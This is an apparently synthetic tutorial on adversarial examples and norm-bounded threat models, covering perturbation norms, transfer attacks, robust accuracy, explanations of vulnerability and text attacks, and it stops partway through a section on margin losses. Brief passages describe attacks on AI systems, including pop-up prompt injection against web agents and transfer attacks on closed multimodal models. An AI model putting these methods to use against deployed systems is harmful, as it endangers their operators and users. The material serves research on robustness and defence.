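# Adversarial Examples and Norm-Bounded Perturbations: The Standard Threat Model and the Attacks It Leaves Out

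## What an adversarial example is and what a threat model states

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The usual illustration is a photograph that looks unaltered to a person but that an image-recognition network wrongly labels "ostrich". Spam that gets past a filter because the sender padded it with innocent words is an older kind of adversarial example. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these inputs, along with tampering with training data and stealing models. In an attack that uses adversarial examples, the model is already trained and the attacker controls only its input.

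Most research is on a narrower problem, in which the attacker starts with an input that the model handles correctly and may change it by no more than a fixed amount, measured by a mathematical norm.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function from a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, to a list of $m$ scores, one for each class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes raw scores $Z(x)$, called logits, and a last step called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

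$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The class with the highest score becomes the label. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is "cat".

An image enters the function as a list of pixel intensities. A grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $hw$ numbers, and a colour image has $3hw$, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1, so a step of 1 becomes about 0.004. The size of a reported change depends on the scale, which therefore matters when comparing results. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report a change of 0.007 for one of their photographs. This was a single step on the scale their network used internally, but would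 be nearly two steps on the 0-to-1 scale.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class: 0.42 when the cat scores 0.66, and 2.30 when its score falls to 0.10. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The guide for doing so is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of $n$ numbers $g_i$, each the rate at which the loss rises as input value $i$ increases. Backpropagation, the procedure behind neural-network training, computes it cheaply. For a small change $\delta$ and correct label $y$,

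$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Changes too small to see can greatly alter a model's output because their effects add up over many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs. If every input shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If $m$ is 0.01 and every input moves by one step of 1/255, each change adds about 0.00004 to the score, and together they add 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen in them, and cite as evidence the success of attacks built on the linear approximation.

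### Four ways to measure a change

The perturbation is the difference between the attacked input and the starting point, $\delta = x' - x$. A norm gives it a single size. The general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the L1 or L2 norm, and letting $p$ grow without limit gives L-infinity. L0 counts the changed entries and is not strictly a norm, though it is usually called one.

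If the attacker changes four grey pixels from (0.10, 0.50, 0.80, 0.30) to (0.12, 0.46, 0.80, 0.34), the perturbation is $\delta$ = (0.02, −0.04, 0, 0.04).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.02 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.10 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0016) = 0.06 |
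| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.04 |

If the attacker instead brightens only the third pixel, from 0.80 to 0.90, the L1 norm is still 0.10, but L0 drops to 1, and L2 and L-infinity both rise to 0.10. Which of the two changes is smaller therefore depends on the norm.

L2 and L1 distances also depend on image size. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.04, the L-infinity distance is 0.04, but the L2 distance is 1.12 and the L1 distance is about 31. An L2 budget from one dataset therefore means little on another whose images are a different size. L0 is ambiguous for colour images, because a count of ten could mean ten pixels or ten colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs.

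### Two origins

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but current research traces back to work on spam filters that began in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, beat linear spam filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. As Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns*, a linear filter gives each word a weight, so the spammer changes the words with the largest weights first.

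Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli disagree. They argue that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure doesn't show whether an attack built for the nonlinear model would also fail.

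*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presented such an attack, which follows the gradient of the classifier's score. Its main test was a detector that counted keywords in the structure of a PDF. Adding objects to a PDF is easy but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The budget was the number of keywords added, which is an L1 bound. With five to ten additions, malicious files almost always evaded a linear detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. The attack also worked on the nonlinear models, though on some of them only when it also steered towards regions where legitimate files were common.

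Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon in image recognition and named it. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to see what a deep network had learned and were not thinking about attackers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label, and expected the object or the background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. In a comparison with random noise on handwritten digits, the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, optimised against a particular model, reduced that model's accuracy to 0%. The sizes 1 and 0.06 are root-mean-square changes per pixel, that is, the L2 norm divided by the square root of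 the number of pixels.

According to Biggio and Roli, this second origin led to the lasting misconception that an adversarial example should be as close to the original as possible. The smallest successful change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but a spammer has no reason to look for it. As Biggio and colleagues point out, an input that barely crosses the decision boundary stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to get a confident error.

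### The broad definition and the narrow one

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input. The narrow definition also requires the input to differ only slightly from one the model handles correctly.

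The narrow version assumes that a small enough change does not alter an image's true class, so a model that changes its answer has made an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. This assumption lets researchers score thousands of attacked images automatically, without asking a person what each one now shows.

The norm-bounded threat model excludes many attacks. Researchers have made audio that a phone recognises as a spoken command but a person hears as noise. Carlini and Wagner note that, strictly speaking, this is not an adversarial example, because it is not similar to any original. Most of the attacks NIST records outside the laboratory are also excluded. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, including some by people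 wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. A mask has no clean starting image from which to measure a distance. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A cropped image does have a starting point, but cropping can change so many pixels that the result exceeds a tight perturbation budget.

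Papers apply even the narrow definition differently. Carlini and colleagues observe that many require the model to classify the original correctly, while others accept any input whose label differs from the original's. This choice affects the measured success rate. If a classifier is right on 80% of clean inputs and the attacker only needs a wrong label, a perturbation of size zero counts as a success on the other 20%.

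### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed actions, and who moves first. Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim without one is either impossible or trivial to falsify, since an attacker with no limits can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Critics must also stay within the threat model to refute a claim. If researchers claim that a defence withstands L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack with an L-infinity size of 0.1 may be useful research, but it refutes the claim only if it also stays within 1.5 in L2.

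The attacker's goal may be any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a specific output the attacker chooses (a targeted attack). Often only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, malware writers want malicious files to pass as harmless and have no use for the opposite error.

Besides a limit on the size of the perturbation, the allowed actions include where the starting point comes from and whether the attacker picks it or receives it at random. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a range of cases, from changes that no person could notice to inputs with no constraint at all. Many papers leave implicit whether the attacker can set pixel values directly or must act on the physical world and let a camera produce them.

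Order of play is the part of a threat model that authors most often omit, and it can decide the result. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, so a defender who moves second can collect samples and train on them. A defender who moves first has to withstand every attack that anyone might later build against that particular model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents this difference for language models, where defences trained on fixed sets of attacks failed once the attacker adapted to them.

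A threat model can be stated without a norm. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in which the attacker shows a deceptive pop-up to a web agent, an AI system that operates a browser. The table compares this threat model with a typical bounded attack on an image classifier.

| Part | Bounded attack on an image classifier | Adaptive pop-up attack on a web agent |
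|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong label | a malicious objective that the visible instructions conceal |
| Knowledge | all parameters and gradients | how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but no weights or gradients |
| Allowed actions | change each pixel value of a given test image by at most 8/255 | rewrite the attack over up to 10 rounds of queries |
| Order of play | the defender fixes the model, then the attacker searches | the defender fixes the defence, then the attacker refines the attack against it |

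### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send queries. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the model returns its confidence for each class, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to attack a classifier. Gray-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

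These labels are imprecise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for using the same word for different assumptions, and recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows something. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. It is safer to list what the attacker knows than to rely on a label such as "black-box".

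Carlini and colleagues recommend following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography by default, which means assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and if queries cannot reveal it. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

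An attacker who cannot see inside a model may still attack it by transfer. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a different model, called a substitute or surrogate, and hopes it also fools the real one. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of a digit dataset. Examples that fooled the first network every time caused 5.9% errors on the second, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.

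Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used the effect to attack commercial services. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a simple substitute model on the outputs, and built adversarial examples on the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them, and a classifier hosted by Google misclassified 88.94% of examples made by the same method.

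Current targets are harder to attack because they produce open-ended text and the attacker usually wants a particular description. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attack multimodal language models, which read images as well as text. They start from one image, choose another as the target, and search for an L-infinity-bounded perturbation that brings the first close to the second inside several openly available image encoders. They then send the perturbed image to closed models, whose parameters they cannot see, and report better transfer than earlier methods.

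The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on how success is defined. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results under a strict rule that requires a similarity score of at least 0.9. Its own attack met that threshold on 3.8% of image pairs against GPT-5.4 and 15.0% against the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6. The average similarity on GPT-5.4 was 0.41, so many of the failed attempts had moved part of the way to the target, and a lower threshold would have given a higher success rate for the same images.

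## Writing down the bounded-perturbation problem

For a bounded attack on an image classifier, the whole threat model comes down to one optimisation problem. The attacker receives an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

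Only $\delta$ varies, while the model, image, label, norm and budget stay fixed. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, often unstated, in more than fifty papers on defences.

The condition on $x+\delta$ keeps every pixel valid. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 can take any value from 0.469 to 0.531, but a nearly white pixel of 0.99 can rise only to 1. Without this condition, the solution could contain values that no image file can store. Files also store values in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 possible values for each number in the image. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. Each starting image therefore has up to about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions, too many to try one by one, so the attacker has to search, usually by following the gradient.

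The attacker wants a wrong label but uses the loss to search for one, because the loss changes smoothly with the input, while small changes to the input usually leave the label the same. Cross-entropy is a fair substitute for the label. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.10 and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then has a probability above 0.50. Between those values, the loss alone does not show whether the label is correct.

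### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the other way round. They fixed the outcome and minimised the size:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label the model assigns and $t$ is a label the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, the condition becomes $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and adjusted the weight until the label changed.

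An attack within budget $\varepsilon$ exists exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The size of that change, or distance, for every test image therefore determines robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose a test set has five images. The model already gets one wrong, so its distance is 0, and the other four have L-infinity distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 8/255 and 20% at a budget of 0.06.

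### Robust error as an average over the data

Robust error is the probability that an image drawn at random has at least one allowed perturbation that makes the model err:

$$\text{robust error}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\ \text{allowed}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the images come from, and the term in brackets is 1 if some attack succeeds and 0 if none does. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the expected value of this term. Since a perturbation of zero is always allowed, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

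*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Out of 100 images, the model gets about 6 wrong with no attack and about 18 more under attack.

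Gilmer and colleagues point out that this number is an expectation over the data and gives no worst-case guarantee. The formula takes the worst perturbation of each image, then averages the results over all images. An attacker who could choose the starting image would succeed every time by choosing one of the 25 in 100 on which the model fails.

Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers run attacks and measure the fraction of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so this fraction is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

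The same inner maximum also appears in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the loss in place of the 0-or-1 error and asked for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the worst case as mild as possible on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

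The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed perturbations. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the defender solves the outer one. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, approximately solves both.

### Which answer counts as wrong

All these formulas compare the model's answer on the attacked image with $y$, the correct label of the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that this is one of three definitions in use. Writing $c(x)$ for the true label of $x$, an attacked input $x'$ counts as adversarial if

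- the prediction changes: $f(x')\neq f(x)$;
- the prediction differs from the original's true label: $f(x')\neq c(x)$;
- the prediction differs from the true label of $x'$ itself: $f(x')\neq c(x')$.

The three definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. Diochnos and colleagues call the condition on the label "truth proximity". When it fails, the definitions can give very different results. For example, a model that is right about every possible input has no errors, but the first two definitions would still count some inputs as errors if the ball crosses a true class boundary.

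Definitions that count only changed predictions can also miss errors that an attacker causes. Diochnos and colleagues study rules over strings of random bits that answer "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and a learned rule checks 20. By their formulas, an attacker needs to flip 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 5 on average to make it wrong. The attack with fewer flips sets the 4 bits that the true rule checks to 1. The true answer becomes "yes" while the learned rule usually still answers "no", so its prediction is wrong but unchanged.

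Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the prediction with the true label of $x'$. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for perturbed points are usually unavailable. Image researchers use the original label instead and keep the budget small enough for truth proximity to be plausible.

### The linear case

For a linear model the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Let the score be $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$, and let the model be right when the score is positive. A perturbation changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ without regard to the others, so the attacker can make each term as low as possible separately. The lowest value of $w_i\delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving input $i$ by $\varepsilon$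 against the sign of its weight:

$$\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i),\qquad s(x+\delta)=s(x)-\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=s(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph (150,528 values) and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the L1 norm is about 1,505, so $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 lowers the score by 1,505 × 0.0157 = 23.6. The model then misclassifies every image with a clean score below 23.6, except some with pixels too close to 0 or 1 to move the full distance.

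The same formula gives the smallest successful change as $s(x)/\|w\|_1$. For an image with a score of 10, this is 0.0066 per value, less than two steps of 1/255.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because, when every value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the terms mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and, with all weights at 0.01 in absolute value, its standard deviation is 0.06. The worst-case shift is 388 times that standard deviation, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. This is why a model can tolerate visible static and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

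The best attack depends on the norm. Under an L2 bound, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Under an L1 bound, the attacker changes only the input with the largest weight, until that input reaches the end of its range.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input replaces the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues: $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. For logistic regression, a linear model with a smooth loss, the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and perturbations with $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

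### Why small perturbations work

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail because they are too linear, whereas researchers before 2014 had suspected that they were too nonlinear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so the sum in the linear case applies to deep networks too. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack made a maxout network, which is built from such components, misclassify 89.4% of the digits. When they trained the network on digits with random noise of plus or minus 0.25, its error rate under attack was still 86.2%. A larger version trained on attacked digits had an error rate of 17.9%.

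Linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient, and larger perturbations matched the gradient less closely. The linear account also explains only how tiny changes add up for a given set of weights, not why training produces a model that is sensitive to them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

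$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\ \text{allowed}} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making a small change to the input. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the model learns such features along with the robust ones. On this view, the model has learned real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

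Their main experiment tests this. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary model choose that class. They then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set would look wrong, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new model trained on it classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

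One objection is that the perturbations might have leaked a little robust information about the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect like this. A stricter version of the experiment answers the objection by assigning each new label from the old one by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, say, became cats. Any visible feature the model learned would then lead it to the wrong answer on the test set, but its accuracy was still 43.7%. It is hard to see how training on perturbations that were only quirks of one model could help another model recognise real photographs.

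The account also explains transfer, since models trained on similar data should pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled set, and attacks built on the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples, and they cite some that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without them.

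Newer work applies the linear argument to features inside the network instead of pixels. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), reading out feature $j$ gives $a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that the overlaps add up.

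In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small synthetic networks from the overlaps between features, and compared it with the attacks that a gradient search found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. As the networks' internal geometry became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause of vulnerability.

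Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the models more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly.

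*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with non-robust features. In a toy dataset with 30 strong and 70 faint features, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 faint ones. Ordinary training kept all 100 in two of the four settings, so faintness alone does not explain the loss. But Elimadi chose in advance to count faint features as non-robust, and it is an open question whether the same thing happens with real photographs.

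Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation has won general acceptance, and that is still a fair description. The relabelling experiment is the strongest piece of evidence, because it used real images and ruled out an obvious alternative. Under both the feature account and the superposition account, making a model robust should lower its accuracy on clean images, because the model loses useful information. Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

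### Comparing budgets across norms

Croce and colleagues set the budgets that most image research now uses, including Bunzel's 2026 comparison. The table gives the average results for the models in each category. The L2 lengths are for perturbations that change every value by the full amount, assuming ImageNet photographs are 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset and budget | L2 length of a full change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
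|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 1.74 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.50 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 1.74 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 6.09 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows describe different sets of perturbations. Changing each of the 3,072 values by the L-infinity limit of 8/255 gives an L2 length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255=1.74$, about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget can change every value by only 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly, but can also change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one does not imply robustness in the other.

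Real attacks behave the same way. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports how often perturbations from attacks under one norm also satisfied the limit for another, using its own budgets. On CIFAR-10, none of the L-infinity perturbations were inside the L2 ball, and 16% of the L2 perturbations were inside the L-infinity ball.

There are several ways to convert a budget, and they give very different answers. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

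| What the L2 ball has to do | L2 radius |
|---|---|
| fit entirely inside the L-infinity ball | 0.03 |
| have roughly the same volume, by the rule $\sqrt{n/\pi}\,\varepsilon$ | 0.98 |
| contain the whole L-infinity ball | 1.74 |

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) gives the volume rule, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) applies it to CIFAR-10. Equal volume is a convenient way to choose comparable experiments, but only the largest radius guarantees anything about a particular perturbation. A proof that no L2 change of up to 1.74 can fool the model also covers every L-infinity change of up to 8/255. Such a proof is hard to obtain. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) cites two L2 methods that could guarantee robustness for only 24% and 25.2% of test images at a radius of 1.75.

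The choice of 8/255 is a convention. Croce and colleagues took it from earlier papers, on the reasoning that the true label should not change within the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more strictly that a classifier has no reason to respond to differences smaller than 1/255, because an ordinary image file discards them. That argument supports a budget below 1/255, but not one eight times larger. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all the attacked images. This objection matters if the defended system has a detector that the attacker doesn't know about, but it matters less if the aim is to measure how sensitive a classifier is.

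Sometimes the budget can be checked against the data. For handwritten digits, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* uses an L2 radius of 1.58 and notes that the closest two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart, so balls of that radius around different digits never overlap. Passing this check does not prove that every image in a ball keeps its label, but failing it would make the budget suspect.

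No norm is best for every task. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) discusses an argument that L-infinity is the better choice because it prevents the true class from changing. It then gives a counterexample with pictures of sports balls. Any two of the images are less than 0.11 apart in L-infinity, so a budget of 0.11 would let the attacker turn one kind of ball into another.

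### Text has no norm

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no word 0.03 away from "good". Two sentences also cannot be subtracted to give a $\delta$. The problem for text therefore replaces the ball with a set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ of allowed rewordings:

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)}L(x',y)$$

One way to define the set is by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The units can be characters or words. "Cat" and "cart" are one character apart. Another way is to let the attacker replace up to $k$ words with synonyms from a fixed list.

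Much of the theory still applies after this change. The definitions of Diochnos and colleagues work for any distance, and their results use Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. They prove that for random strings of $n$ bits, changing about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits is enough to raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For 10,000-bit strings, that is 117 bits. They stress that the result does not extend to natural data such as images or speech, and English sentences are even less like random bits.

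The assumption that small changes preserve meaning carries over least well from images to text. Small pixel changes rarely alter what a photograph shows, but a single edit to a text can reverse the correct answer, such as changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" in a prescription or adding "not" to a film review. Edit distance can also be large when the meaning stays the same, since a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

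Synonym lists fix some of this but create other problems. "Lender" may replace "bank" in a sentence about loans but not in one about rivers, so a list that ignores context will produce nonsense. Several swaps that are harmless one at a time can also shift the meaning together. The list is also part of the threat model, so if two papers use different lists, their robust accuracies are not comparable, even when both allow three swaps. The length of the text matters too, because three swaps change a much larger share of a headline than of a long article.

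The attacker also can't follow the gradient in small, continuous steps. The gradient can suggest which words to try, but the attacker still has to test real words one by one. Having a finite set of choices can help the defender when few swaps are allowed. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 4,851 versions with at most two swaps, so a computer can check them all and determine exactly whether any of them fools the model. If the attacker may swap every word, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions, too many to check.

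### Five assumptions in the formula

Every symbol in the bounded problem makes a commitment about the attack, whether or not a paper states it.

1. There is a given starting point. The attacker receives $x$ and modifies it, which does not describe a spammer who writes a message from scratch.
2. The true answer is constant over the ball. The loss compares $x+\delta$ with the label of $x$, so the label must still be correct after any allowed change.
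3. Size is the measure of what is allowed. The attacker may do anything with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ and nothing beyond it, whatever the change means to a person.
4. There is one input with one fixed correct answer. A single $x$ goes with a single $y$, which leaves no room for a picture and a caption that support different answers.
5. The attacker makes a single move. The attacker chooses $\delta$ once, the model answers once, and nothing that happens afterwards counts.

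## Choosing the attacker's goal: any error or a chosen error

The bounded problem as written so far raises the loss on the correct class $y$, which suits an attacker who is content with any wrong label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ lowers the loss on $t$ instead:

$$\text{untargeted: }\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\,y)\qquad\qquad\text{targeted: }\min_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\,t)$$

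Both searches have the same limits on $\delta$, but they push the logits in different directions, given by the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. The earlier photograph had scores of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Raising the loss on "cat" pushes the cat logit down with weight 0.34 and pushes dog and fox up with weights 0.24 and 0.10, so the likely result is "dog". Lowering the loss on "fox" pushes fox up with weight 0.90 and pushes down both cat and dog, even though dog is the logit that the first search raises most.

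### The margin loss

A targeted attack succeeds when the target's logit is the highest, and Carlini and Wagner built their loss directly on that comparison:

$$M_t(x')=\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t$$

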